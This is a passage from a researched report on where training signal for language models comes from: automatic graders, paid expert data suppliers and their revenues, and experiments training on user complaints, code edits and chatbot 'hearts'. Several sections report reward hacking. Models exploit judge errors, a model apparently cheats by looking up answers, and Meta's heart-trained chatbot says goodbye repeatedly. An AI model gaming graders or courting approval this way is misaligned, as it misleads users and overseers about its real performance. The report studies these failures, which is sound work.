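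RLHF also reuses human work, by training a reward model on people's labels. But developers need fresh labels as the model's answers change, whereas they can keep using the correct answer to a sum to check the model however it writes.

A task also stops being useful once the model solves it on all 16 attempts, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from it. A model that improves quickly therefore uses up its tasks quickly and needs harder replacements, which probably take longer to write and require rarer experts. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates counts RL environments among the data on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions, which suggests that human work is still a substantial input.

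Models can write some of the automatic checks. DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated tests for thousands of coding contest problems. It then removed the tests that correct submissions failed and, from the rest, kept those that faulty submissions failed. This worked because contestants had already submitted many correct and faulty solutions.

### Where the automatic scores go wrong

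Collecting more labels reduces noise, which human labels tend to have, but not bias, which AI labels tend to have. If people would choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, a sample of 100 human labels could easily show anything from 50% to 70%, but 10,000 would come within about a point of the true figure. If an AI judge favours long answers and chooses A only 45% of the time, 10,000 of its labels will give a very precise estimate of 45% and wrongly rank B above A.

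*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes combining AI labels with human ones to deal with this bias. Developers using this approach would still need raters to check the AI judge, but they may need far fewer.

A model can also learn to exploit a judge's errors during training. DeepSeek found that as its helpfulness reward rose, the model's performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, and used no learned reward models for reasoning.

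Programs make mistakes as graders too. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions from an easy mathematics test. For 2 of the 25 questions that the RL-trained model answered correctly, none of its reasoning was valid. A program that checks only the final number would have rewarded those answers. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a more capable model can go further and look for the answers.

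Even without human raters, grading can limit the pace of development when work is hard or slow to check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it couldn't easily tell whether they were correct. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, only about seven points above DeepSeek-V3.

Gains on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. When DeepSeek trained its readable model mainly on reasoning, the model's AIME score rose by 15 points, but its AlpacaEval score rose by less than six and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell by almost four. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than fine-tuning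 did. But the resulting reasoning helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

### Whether this training creates new ability

Preference training seems mostly to bring out abilities that a model already has. To test whether training with automatic checks does the same, researchers have given models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on its first try, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

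Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, mostly at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already write, and made some other solutions rarer. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, enabled models to solve problems that the base model couldn't.

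*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges that conclusion by following individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but even more went from solvable to unsolved, so the gains did not show in the overall score. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

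That is good evidence that training can extend what a model does in practice, but 256 failures don't prove that the model lacked the ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

A model can also gain what looks like a new ability by improving at skills it already has but rarely gets right. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new skills in roughly this way.

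*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that the effect of training depends on what a model can already do, sharpening what it does well and possibly adding new behaviour near the edge of its ability. That seems the most plausible reading, though Yue and colleagues tested models far smaller than today's frontier ones.

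Customers benefit whether training teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at producing solutions its base model could already find, because a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts has no practical use. The distinction matters more for how long a developer can keep improving one base model. If training only improves reliability, the gains should shrink as the model approaches the limit of what its base could already do, and adding tasks and graders won't replace the next pre-training run.

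## What developers spend on human work, and who does it

People have to write the tasks and graders that replace human judgment in training, and frontier developers buy much of that work from outside suppliers. Developers rarely publish what they pay. Most of the available figures come from suppliers, investors or documents that reached the press.

### What the suppliers earn

Surge AI and Scale AI led the business in 2024. Mercor, which three university dropouts founded in 2023 as a recruitment company, has since grown faster than either. Mercor's half-year figure in the table comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The other figures come from Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors.

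| Supplier | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 |
| Mercor | $614 million | January to June 2026 |
| Mercor | $2 billion, annualised | Mid-2026 |
| Handshake | $1 billion, annualised | 2026 |
| micro1 | $500 million, annualised | August 2026 |
| Turing | about $300 million, annualised | Not given |

An annualised figure, or run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Mercor's $2 billion run rate is based on billings of about $167 million in June 2026, and the company has never billed $2 billion in a full year.

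The $2 billion figure comes from Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who announced it in a post on X, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. It is plausible. The Information's half-year total, which came from a financial document, averages about $102 million a month. If monthly billing more than doubled between January and June, as Mercor's other figures suggest, then $167 million in June, or $2 billion a year, is about right.

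Other run rates are less reliable. For September 2025, *Who's making the most money in AI?* reports that Foody announced $500 million, while Forbes Hrvatska's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* gives more than $1 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates $760 million for the end of that year, which supports the lower figure.

These sums are gross billings. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its billings to contractors, so roughly $410 million of the $614 million went to them. Mercor kept about $200 million to cover its staff, software and everything else. Surge hasn't disclosed how it divides its revenue.

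Mercor's growth exaggerates how quickly developers' total spending has risen, because part of it is business that left Scale AI. The total has still very probably grown a good deal. Mercor, Handshake and micro1 together bill at an annual rate of about $3.5 billion. Surge and Scale took in $2.1 billion in 2024, when the other three earned very little from this work.

Less is known about individual buyers. Contrary Research reports that Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024 and that Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year. It also reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a single year, though the company's actual spending may differ.

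### From cheap labels to expert tasks

Early in the AI boom, suppliers such as Scale hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Contrary Research says that most of Surge's competitors still pay workers in poorer countries about $5 an hour. In August 2026, Surge's worker platform, Data Annotation, advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Mercor claims to pay more than 30,000 experts an average of $95 an hour, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*.

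The higher pay is for a different kind of work. Mercor hires consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors to write tests and rubrics (Fortune, 2025). In an example from ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a developer wants its model to make better PowerPoint slides. A supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, and hires management consultants and designers to write the rubric for judging slide decks. For programming, suppliers buy companies' private code, including the record of each bug and how an engineer fixed it.

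A larger project can involve hundreds of people. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a set of tests for which Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. They spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software. If each of them worked eight-hour days for that long, the project took 10,000 to 20,000 hours and cost $1 million to $2 million at Mercor's average rate.

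Prices for a single environment vary widely. Dagher cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $300,000 for a convincing copy of a Slack-style workplace. Wong, in *The data industry is still immature*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay over $1 million per environment. Both could be right, because environments sold to only one customer cost four to five times as much as those sold to several. An exclusive version of the $300,000 workplace would then cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million.

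Suppliers spend some of this money on frontier models rather than human work, using them to generate data and judge attempts. Foody has said that Mercor spends more on tokens than on its employees, not counting contractors.

### What a billion dollars buys

At $100 an hour, $1 billion buys 10 million hours of work, or about 5,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. If the supplier keeps a third, the workers' share buys about 3,300 working years. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in 2022 was far smaller, with about 40 contractors. At $5 an hour, $1 billion would buy 100,000 working years, but developers evidently prefer a twentieth as many hours from people who know the subject.

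The suppliers' headcounts suggest a larger workforce than these hours do. Surge works with more than a million people and Mercor with 30,000 to 50,000, but few can be working full time. Outlook Business reports that Mercor pays contractors over $4 million a day. At $95 an hour, that is about 42,000 hours, or less than an hour and a half a day for each of 30,000 people. About 7,700 full-time workers could supply the same hours over a year.

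Developers spend much more on computing than on human work. In 2024, Meta paid Surge $150 million, while its capital spending was about $39 billion, mostly on servers, data centres and networks. That is about 260 times as much, but the ratio exaggerates the difference because Meta also bought data from other suppliers, including Scale, and its servers last for years and also run its social networks.

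The chief executive of Turing gives a much higher estimate, saying that AI companies spend 10 to 20% as much on data as on computing. He sells data, so he has an interest in the number. Contrary Research applied his percentages to half of the roughly $700 billion that the largest American cloud companies plan to invest in 2026, and got a market of $35 billion to $70 billion. The suppliers in the table together earn about $6 billion, even when figures from different years are added up. Developers also do some of this work in-house, but probably not enough to explain the gap. More likely, much of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers and involves no spending on data.

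### Quality is harder to buy than hours

Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck" (quoted in Dagher). Experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A faulty environment can teach a model the wrong thing and force the developer to throw away the training run, wasting computing power as well as wages.

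Cheap labels can contain errors that buyers don't notice. In 2022 Surge checked GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labeled by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels to be severely wrong. For example, the sarcastic comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" was labeled as love. Surge had a strong incentive to find errors because it charges more than its rivals, but examples like this one are hard to dispute.

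Paying more doesn't remove the problem, and it attracts fraud. Forbes Hrvatska reports that a Mercor manager responsible for Anthropic's projects hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Former employees also suspected that North Korean operatives were working for Mercor under stolen identities, sometimes on projects for American developers. Colleagues thought their code was excellent, so the danger in their case was to security rather than data quality.

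Working conditions also affect supply. Business Insider surveyed more than 60 data workers, who often found the work monotonous and chaotic, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* cites former Mercor staff who described teams working until 2 a.m. to meet unrealistic deadlines. This haste probably has some effect on the finished data, but nobody has measured it.

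Bad treatment of workers helped turn Mercor into a competitor of Scale. Early in 2024, Scale asked Mercor to find it 1,200 software engineers. The recruits complained of missed pay, and Mercor's Foody decided to work directly with the model developers instead of through Scale.

### When customers left Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new research group. Scale's other customers now had to worry that a competitor would learn what they were training their models to do. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Contrary Research says that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts, and that Mercor and Surge quickly picked up the business.

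The release record shows no obvious sign that losing a main supplier of human data slowed the companies that left. It should have slowed them if human data were a tight bottleneck. OpenAI launched GPT-5 about two months after the deal, and Google took the lead on the ECI with Gemini 3 Pro later that year. The average time between successive leaders was also shorter at the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

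This is a weak test, however, because the companies had probably collected most of the data for those models before June, and a developer that postponed a model by a few weeks because it lacked data would have little reason to announce it. The episode does show that developers could replace a large supplier within months. OpenAI also dropped Surge in 2025, but kept buying from Mercor and another supplier, Invisible.

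Meta's stake in Scale didn't give it the leading model either. Muse Spark, released ten months after the deal, still trailed the leading model, though by less than Llama 4 had. Meta had also rebuilt its research team in the meantime, so the improvement can't be credited to Scale's data.

A security breach at Mercor in March 2026 put customers and contractors at risk. Meta suspended its work with the company and hadn't resumed it by late July. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Mercor, and its run rate still doubled to $2 billion within about four months.

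### Purchases by Chinese laboratories

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure is a secondhand estimate from two entrepreneurs on the selling side of the industry, who told Forbes they got it from executives at two buyers, Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). It covers every kind of data labelling, with no separate amount for RL environments.

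The known sales of individual companies add up to much less. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk puts Chinese customers at about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, which would be $40 million a year even at the June run rate. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that in December Foody put the share below 1%. AfterQuery, a smaller supplier, earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Surge, Turing and others would have to account for most of the remaining $400 million or so, which is possible, but their Chinese sales aren't public.

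Even if the full $500 million is right, it is small compared with what Chinese companies spend on AI infrastructure. The research firm Rhodium forecasts that 13 listed Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in it this year (*China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026).

These purchases may help followers more than leaders. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* reports that suppliers sell some datasets ready-made to several customers, and that access to American data lets Chinese companies skip months of development and testing. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. According to Wong, however, Chinese laboratories find bought data relatively poor and usually prefer to build their own. The two accounts could describe different laboratories, and neither includes a measurement.

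### What the spending says about the return

Companies that keep paying billions of dollars for human work presumably expect it to improve their models, but the amount they spend is much weaker evidence of how large the improvement is. A developer should keep buying data until the next dollar would do more good spent on chips, so its budget reflects the value of the last hours it bought rather than what it would lose without any. Expert work could be a small part of total costs and still be indispensable. Developers might also be overpaying because they are afraid of falling behind.

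ChinaTalk argues that the return is large because the gains between releases in the same generation, such as from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, come entirely from post-training, where most of this data is used. That claim is too sweeping, because OpenAI's European declarations suggest that some of its point releases had new pre-training runs. Post-training also includes a great deal of computing and research that no supplier sells.

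In a published, direct test of its own product, Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model, on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists. EconoTimes reports that the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. If each task took eight hours to write, the wages came to about $1.5 million at Mercor's average rate, which is cheap for a gain of that size. But the result comes from the seller, and the test compares the model only with itself before this training. Without a second copy trained for just as long on free public tasks, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the experts' work.

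## Experiments on learning from recorded user conversations

Experts charge by the hour for feedback, but chatbot users leave it in conversation logs for free. Researchers test how useful this feedback is by training models on recorded conversations and checking whether the models improve. Chatbot companies hold the largest logs, so outside researchers mostly rely on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

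WildChat holds more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free use of OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare anonymous models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that WildChat conversations are longer and contain more complex instructions than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because WildChat users were mostly doing everyday tasks. Arena users were testing the models, so they made more odd or badly defined requests.

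### What users write after the first answer

Jin and colleagues, a team from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat into five kinds.

| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Retries with feedback outnumber praise by about 21 to 1. After the fifth turn, these retries make up 83% of user messages, so people still writing by then are mostly trying to get a better answer to an earlier request.

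The shares depend on what counts as feedback. If every retry and all praise count, feedback makes up about 45% of the messages after the first request. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their sample is small, and they count requests for missing information as feedback, whereas GPT-4o may have classified these as new requests. Models also aren't very reliable at identifying feedback. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the researchers' labels (praise, complaint or neither) only 55% of the time.

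### Turning a complaint into a training pair

Jin and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. It has two variants, and the first starts from users' complaints. One user, for example, replied to a ten-step drawing plan that she had only ten minutes on the train. A model flags her reply as feedback, and the model in training rewrites its plan in light of it. A reward model scores both plans, and the researchers discard the pair if the new plan scores lower. A further filter removes pairs of poor overall quality. The model then trains on the remaining pairs using a version of DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred answer. The training prompt also includes a "persona", a short summary of what the user's past conversations suggest she likes.

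Many requests never get a useful reply. In the second variant, the model generates 64 answers to each of these requests, and a reward model that is also given the persona picks the best and worst as the training pair.

The table shows win rates for the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for versions of it trained with and without information about the user. AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard use general requests. In the last column, an AI judge reads a WildChat user's history and predicts whether that user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one.

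| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Predicted user choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9% | 21.3% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 34.7% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 35.2% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Rewards without the persona | 77.0% | 64.4% | 47.9% |
| Rewards with the persona | 77.9% | 64.3% | 51.3% |

The model reached 77.9% with information about users and 77.0% on the same prompts when the reward model had no such information, so nearly all of the gain came from the reward model and the prompts. Information about users made a clearer difference in the last column, where it added three to six points. Ten human participants preferred the RLHI models to the starting model more than 70% of the time, but they didn't compare the RLHI models with the versions trained without user information.

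Without filtering, the rewriting variant gained only 2.5 points on the user test instead of 23.4. The filters rely on a reward model, so the method still depends on the kind of preference labels that user data might replace. A model trained on conversations from 1,268 users also did better on the user test than one trained on a similar amount of data from ten users.

The rewriting variant also raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8, but no real users took part in that experiment. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and generated complaints such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The result is evidence that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but the annotators had found the errors, which many real users couldn't do.

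All the experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters. To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's side of the WildChat conversations with replies from Llama. A user's complaint might therefore concern a fault that Llama's reply didn't have. This mismatch probably weakened the signal, and a company with complaints about its own model's answers could do better.

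### Whether complaints make good training data

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether complaints help. They took prompts whose first answers had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt and the complaint. GPT-4o-mini also answered randomly chosen prompts for comparison. The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 answers of each kind. The table gives the results for WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

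| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| To random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| To prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst scores of the three training methods on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it again did worst on WildBench, and it improved only Vicuna's scores on MT-Bench.

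One likely reason is that the training example leaves out the user's complaint. A model trained on "How can I develop a habit of drawing daily?" followed by a plan to draw for ten minutes on a train learns to assume limits that nobody mentioned. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that WildBench requests are usually clear, and that a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

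Praise was an even less reliable guide. In the LMSYS conversations, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than random ones, partly because some users were encouraging the model to do harmful things. Training that simply favoured praised answers over those that drew complaints left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score, but Mistral, which started much lower, improved.

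Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that users' complaints are useful and that the usual tests miss their value. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the complaints, and a judge model that was given the complaint checked whether each revision had dealt with it. For 1,000 real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

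They then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. Another judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the original request and both revisions but not the complaint. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's, and otherwise chose the other answer or called a tie. A possible explanation comes from a separate test on answers with planted errors, in which revisions made without feedback were more likely to change the style and leave the content alone, and the judge seemed to reward that.

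This explains some of what Liu and colleagues found. In one of their tests on LMSYS data, a reward model compared new answers written with and without the complaint. Answers written with the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model wasn't given the complaint, which fits the blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. But they won only 48% of the time even when it was.

The training results are harder to explain by a general blind spot in the judge, which should have lowered scores on both benchmarks. GPT-4 judged both, and it gave the models trained with WildChat complaints the best marks on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, although they expect their findings to hold for training.

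Their data also partly supports the argument that user feedback is noisy. Before testing the real complaints, they removed those that reflected only one person's wishes, such as one from a user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe but hadn't said so. This left only 47.9% of the complaints. Their check for fixes is also unreliable on real complaints. Its agreement with human annotation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

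The two findings are compatible, because a user's complaint can be useful for fixing the answer that prompted it and still be poor training data for answering other people.

### Learning without a rewritten answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting and use a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The answer is "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only one word. The researchers put her objection into the prompt as a future message and have the model calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of that same answer. They compare this with the probability it gave the token before:

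advantage = ln(probability with the user's reply ÷ probability without it)

In an invented example, the user's objection cuts the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 6%, which gives the comma an advantage of −2.3, and raises the probability of "YES" itself from 80% to 90%, which gives it an advantage of 0.12. Training then makes the comma much less likely and "YES" slightly more likely when the prompt contains no objection. If the user had changed the subject, most probabilities would barely change and the model would learn almost nothing. The method needs no reward model or preference labels, but it can work only if the model can already interpret the complaint correctly.

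The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. With the same number of uncurated conversations, the AlpacaEval gain was about half as large and the score on hard prompts fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one on hard prompts.

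As a check, they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded answers, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Recorded answers go out of date as models improve, but users' reactions to them can still be useful.

### Separating general lessons from personal ones

If about half of complaints apply only to the person who made them, a developer needs a way to separate those from the rest. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and compare each part with the original request. A part counts as a fix if every good answer to the request must satisfy it, and as a refinement if it only narrows the choice among good answers, as the ten-minute limit does for the drawing plan. In real logs, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as unusable.

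The researchers then train two small add-ons to the model. One learns the fixes by self-distillation, making them part of the model's normal behaviour. The other checks whether a refinement would improve each new answer. On a model with 14 billion parameters, this raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from about 65.9% to 69.7%, and the AlpacaEval score from 63.8% to 66.4%. Training a single add-on on both fixes and refinements produced less than half of each gain. This supports training them separately, although the full system can also revise its answer a second time, which may account for some of the difference.

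Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with feedback from simulated users. An AI annotator found fully usable feedback on 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones, and the gap barely narrowed when the types of task were matched. So experiments with simulated users, including the reasoning test by Jin and colleagues, probably overstate what a company could learn from its logs.

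### Learning from what users write instead

A programmer who rejects a suggested line of code and types another has provided the answer the model should have given. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such corrections to train Tencent's code-completion model. Their system notes the code on either side of the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished editing there, and records the code now between them. Another model trims this to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe code. The completion model then learns to produce the remaining code.

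The main training set had 50,000 examples. The product had more than 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each per day, so those examples equal less than 2% of one day's requests. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

These are monthly before-and-after figures, so changes in the programmers' projects or habits could explain some of the rise. The acceptance rate could also have risen because the model made fewer suggestions, since its training included examples of when to suggest nothing. But the share of all code that the model wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so fewer suggestions are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

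### Gains on familiar tests and gains elsewhere

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps. The researchers fine-tuned a model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts published by the Arena, with results that closely track the site's rankings. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate rose to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%.

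The researchers found that these gains on Arena-style prompts didn't extend to broader abilities. A developer with plenty of Arena data could therefore raise its leaderboard rank without making a generally better model.

The other experiments fit this pattern fairly well, with most of their reported gains on tests in which an AI judge compares answers to chat requests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, self-distillation changed each of the four models' scores by less than a point, and the system built by Li and colleagues changed its larger model's score by about a tenth of a point. Jin and colleagues reported a gain of about five points on that exam, but they used the annotators' marks on faulty steps to get it. So far, real conversations seem to have done more to improve how models answer than to increase their knowledge.

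### When a model keeps learning from its users

Most of these experiments train a model once on a fixed set of conversations, whereas a product could keep learning as people use it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with very small models. In most of the trials, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

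When the judge was given the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed at about that level in a year-long trial. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's reaction, its score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge the attempts from the reactions of more realistic simulated users. Three of five trials collapsed after the first night. In each, the judge had accepted one to three failed attempts as successes because the user had politely given up, with words such as "thank you so much for trying". With an improved judge that counted only clear verdicts, four of five trials stayed close to the ideal for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of the self-judged trials, even though their lessons still contained few mistakes.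 Kongsilp thinks there were too few lessons to sustain the skill.

A frontier developer might not see the same collapse. The models were tiny, Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and what the models learned or forgot was mostly how to complete a purchase. A company would also normally mix in other training data and test each update before release.

In another experiment, the model worked as a customer-service agent for simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had really changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. The same could happen with real users when they hand over work whose results they can't check. Neither reading their reactions more accurately nor collecting more of them would solve this problem.

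## Live products trained on users' reactions

A company with a live product can use an A/B test to measure how people react to a retrained model, which it can't learn from recorded conversations. It gives the new model to one random group of users and the old model to another. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change of model. Companies choose which tests to publish, though, and probably publish successes more readily than failures.

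### Meta's trial with hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write answers that would attract more hearts.

Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, but Meta's researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings because hearts were a slightly better predictor of which new users would stay. Users whose share of answers marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. This is a correlation, and people who give hearts on their first day may already like the product.

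The researchers trained a reward model on a million past answers, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict the chance that an answer would get one. At the rate users normally give hearts, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. Each user had seen a single answer, so the data contained no side-by-side comparisons, but their absence seems to matter little. When the researchers split Anthropic's public comparisons into single answers marked good or bad, their reward model's accuracy fell by only about 3%.

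To check the predictions, Meta scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Meta could therefore tell fairly reliably, before any live test, whether a new version would attract more hearts.

The next step was to train three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and two also had a reward for predicted hearts. Training took one to two days on 256 chips.

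| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, Meta assigned users at random to one of the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts. The baseline got about 1,000 hearts per million answers, and the other two got about 1,097 (a 9.7% rise) and 1,280 (a 28% rise). The 95% interval runs from less than 1% to 19% for the first rise and from 19% to 37% for the second. These intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, when one user can leave many hearts. The 28% rise is still very likely real, but the 9.7% rise could be due to chance.

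Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but those percentages don't mean much because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points implies that raters would choose the baseline's answer over the most heart-trained model's about 56% of the time.

The farewells are an example of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model with the strongest heart reward said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish and then "ok". Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

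However, the farewells account for very little of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so there was little reason to expect that training on hearts would make the chatbot more accurate.

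### Code suggestions at Cursor

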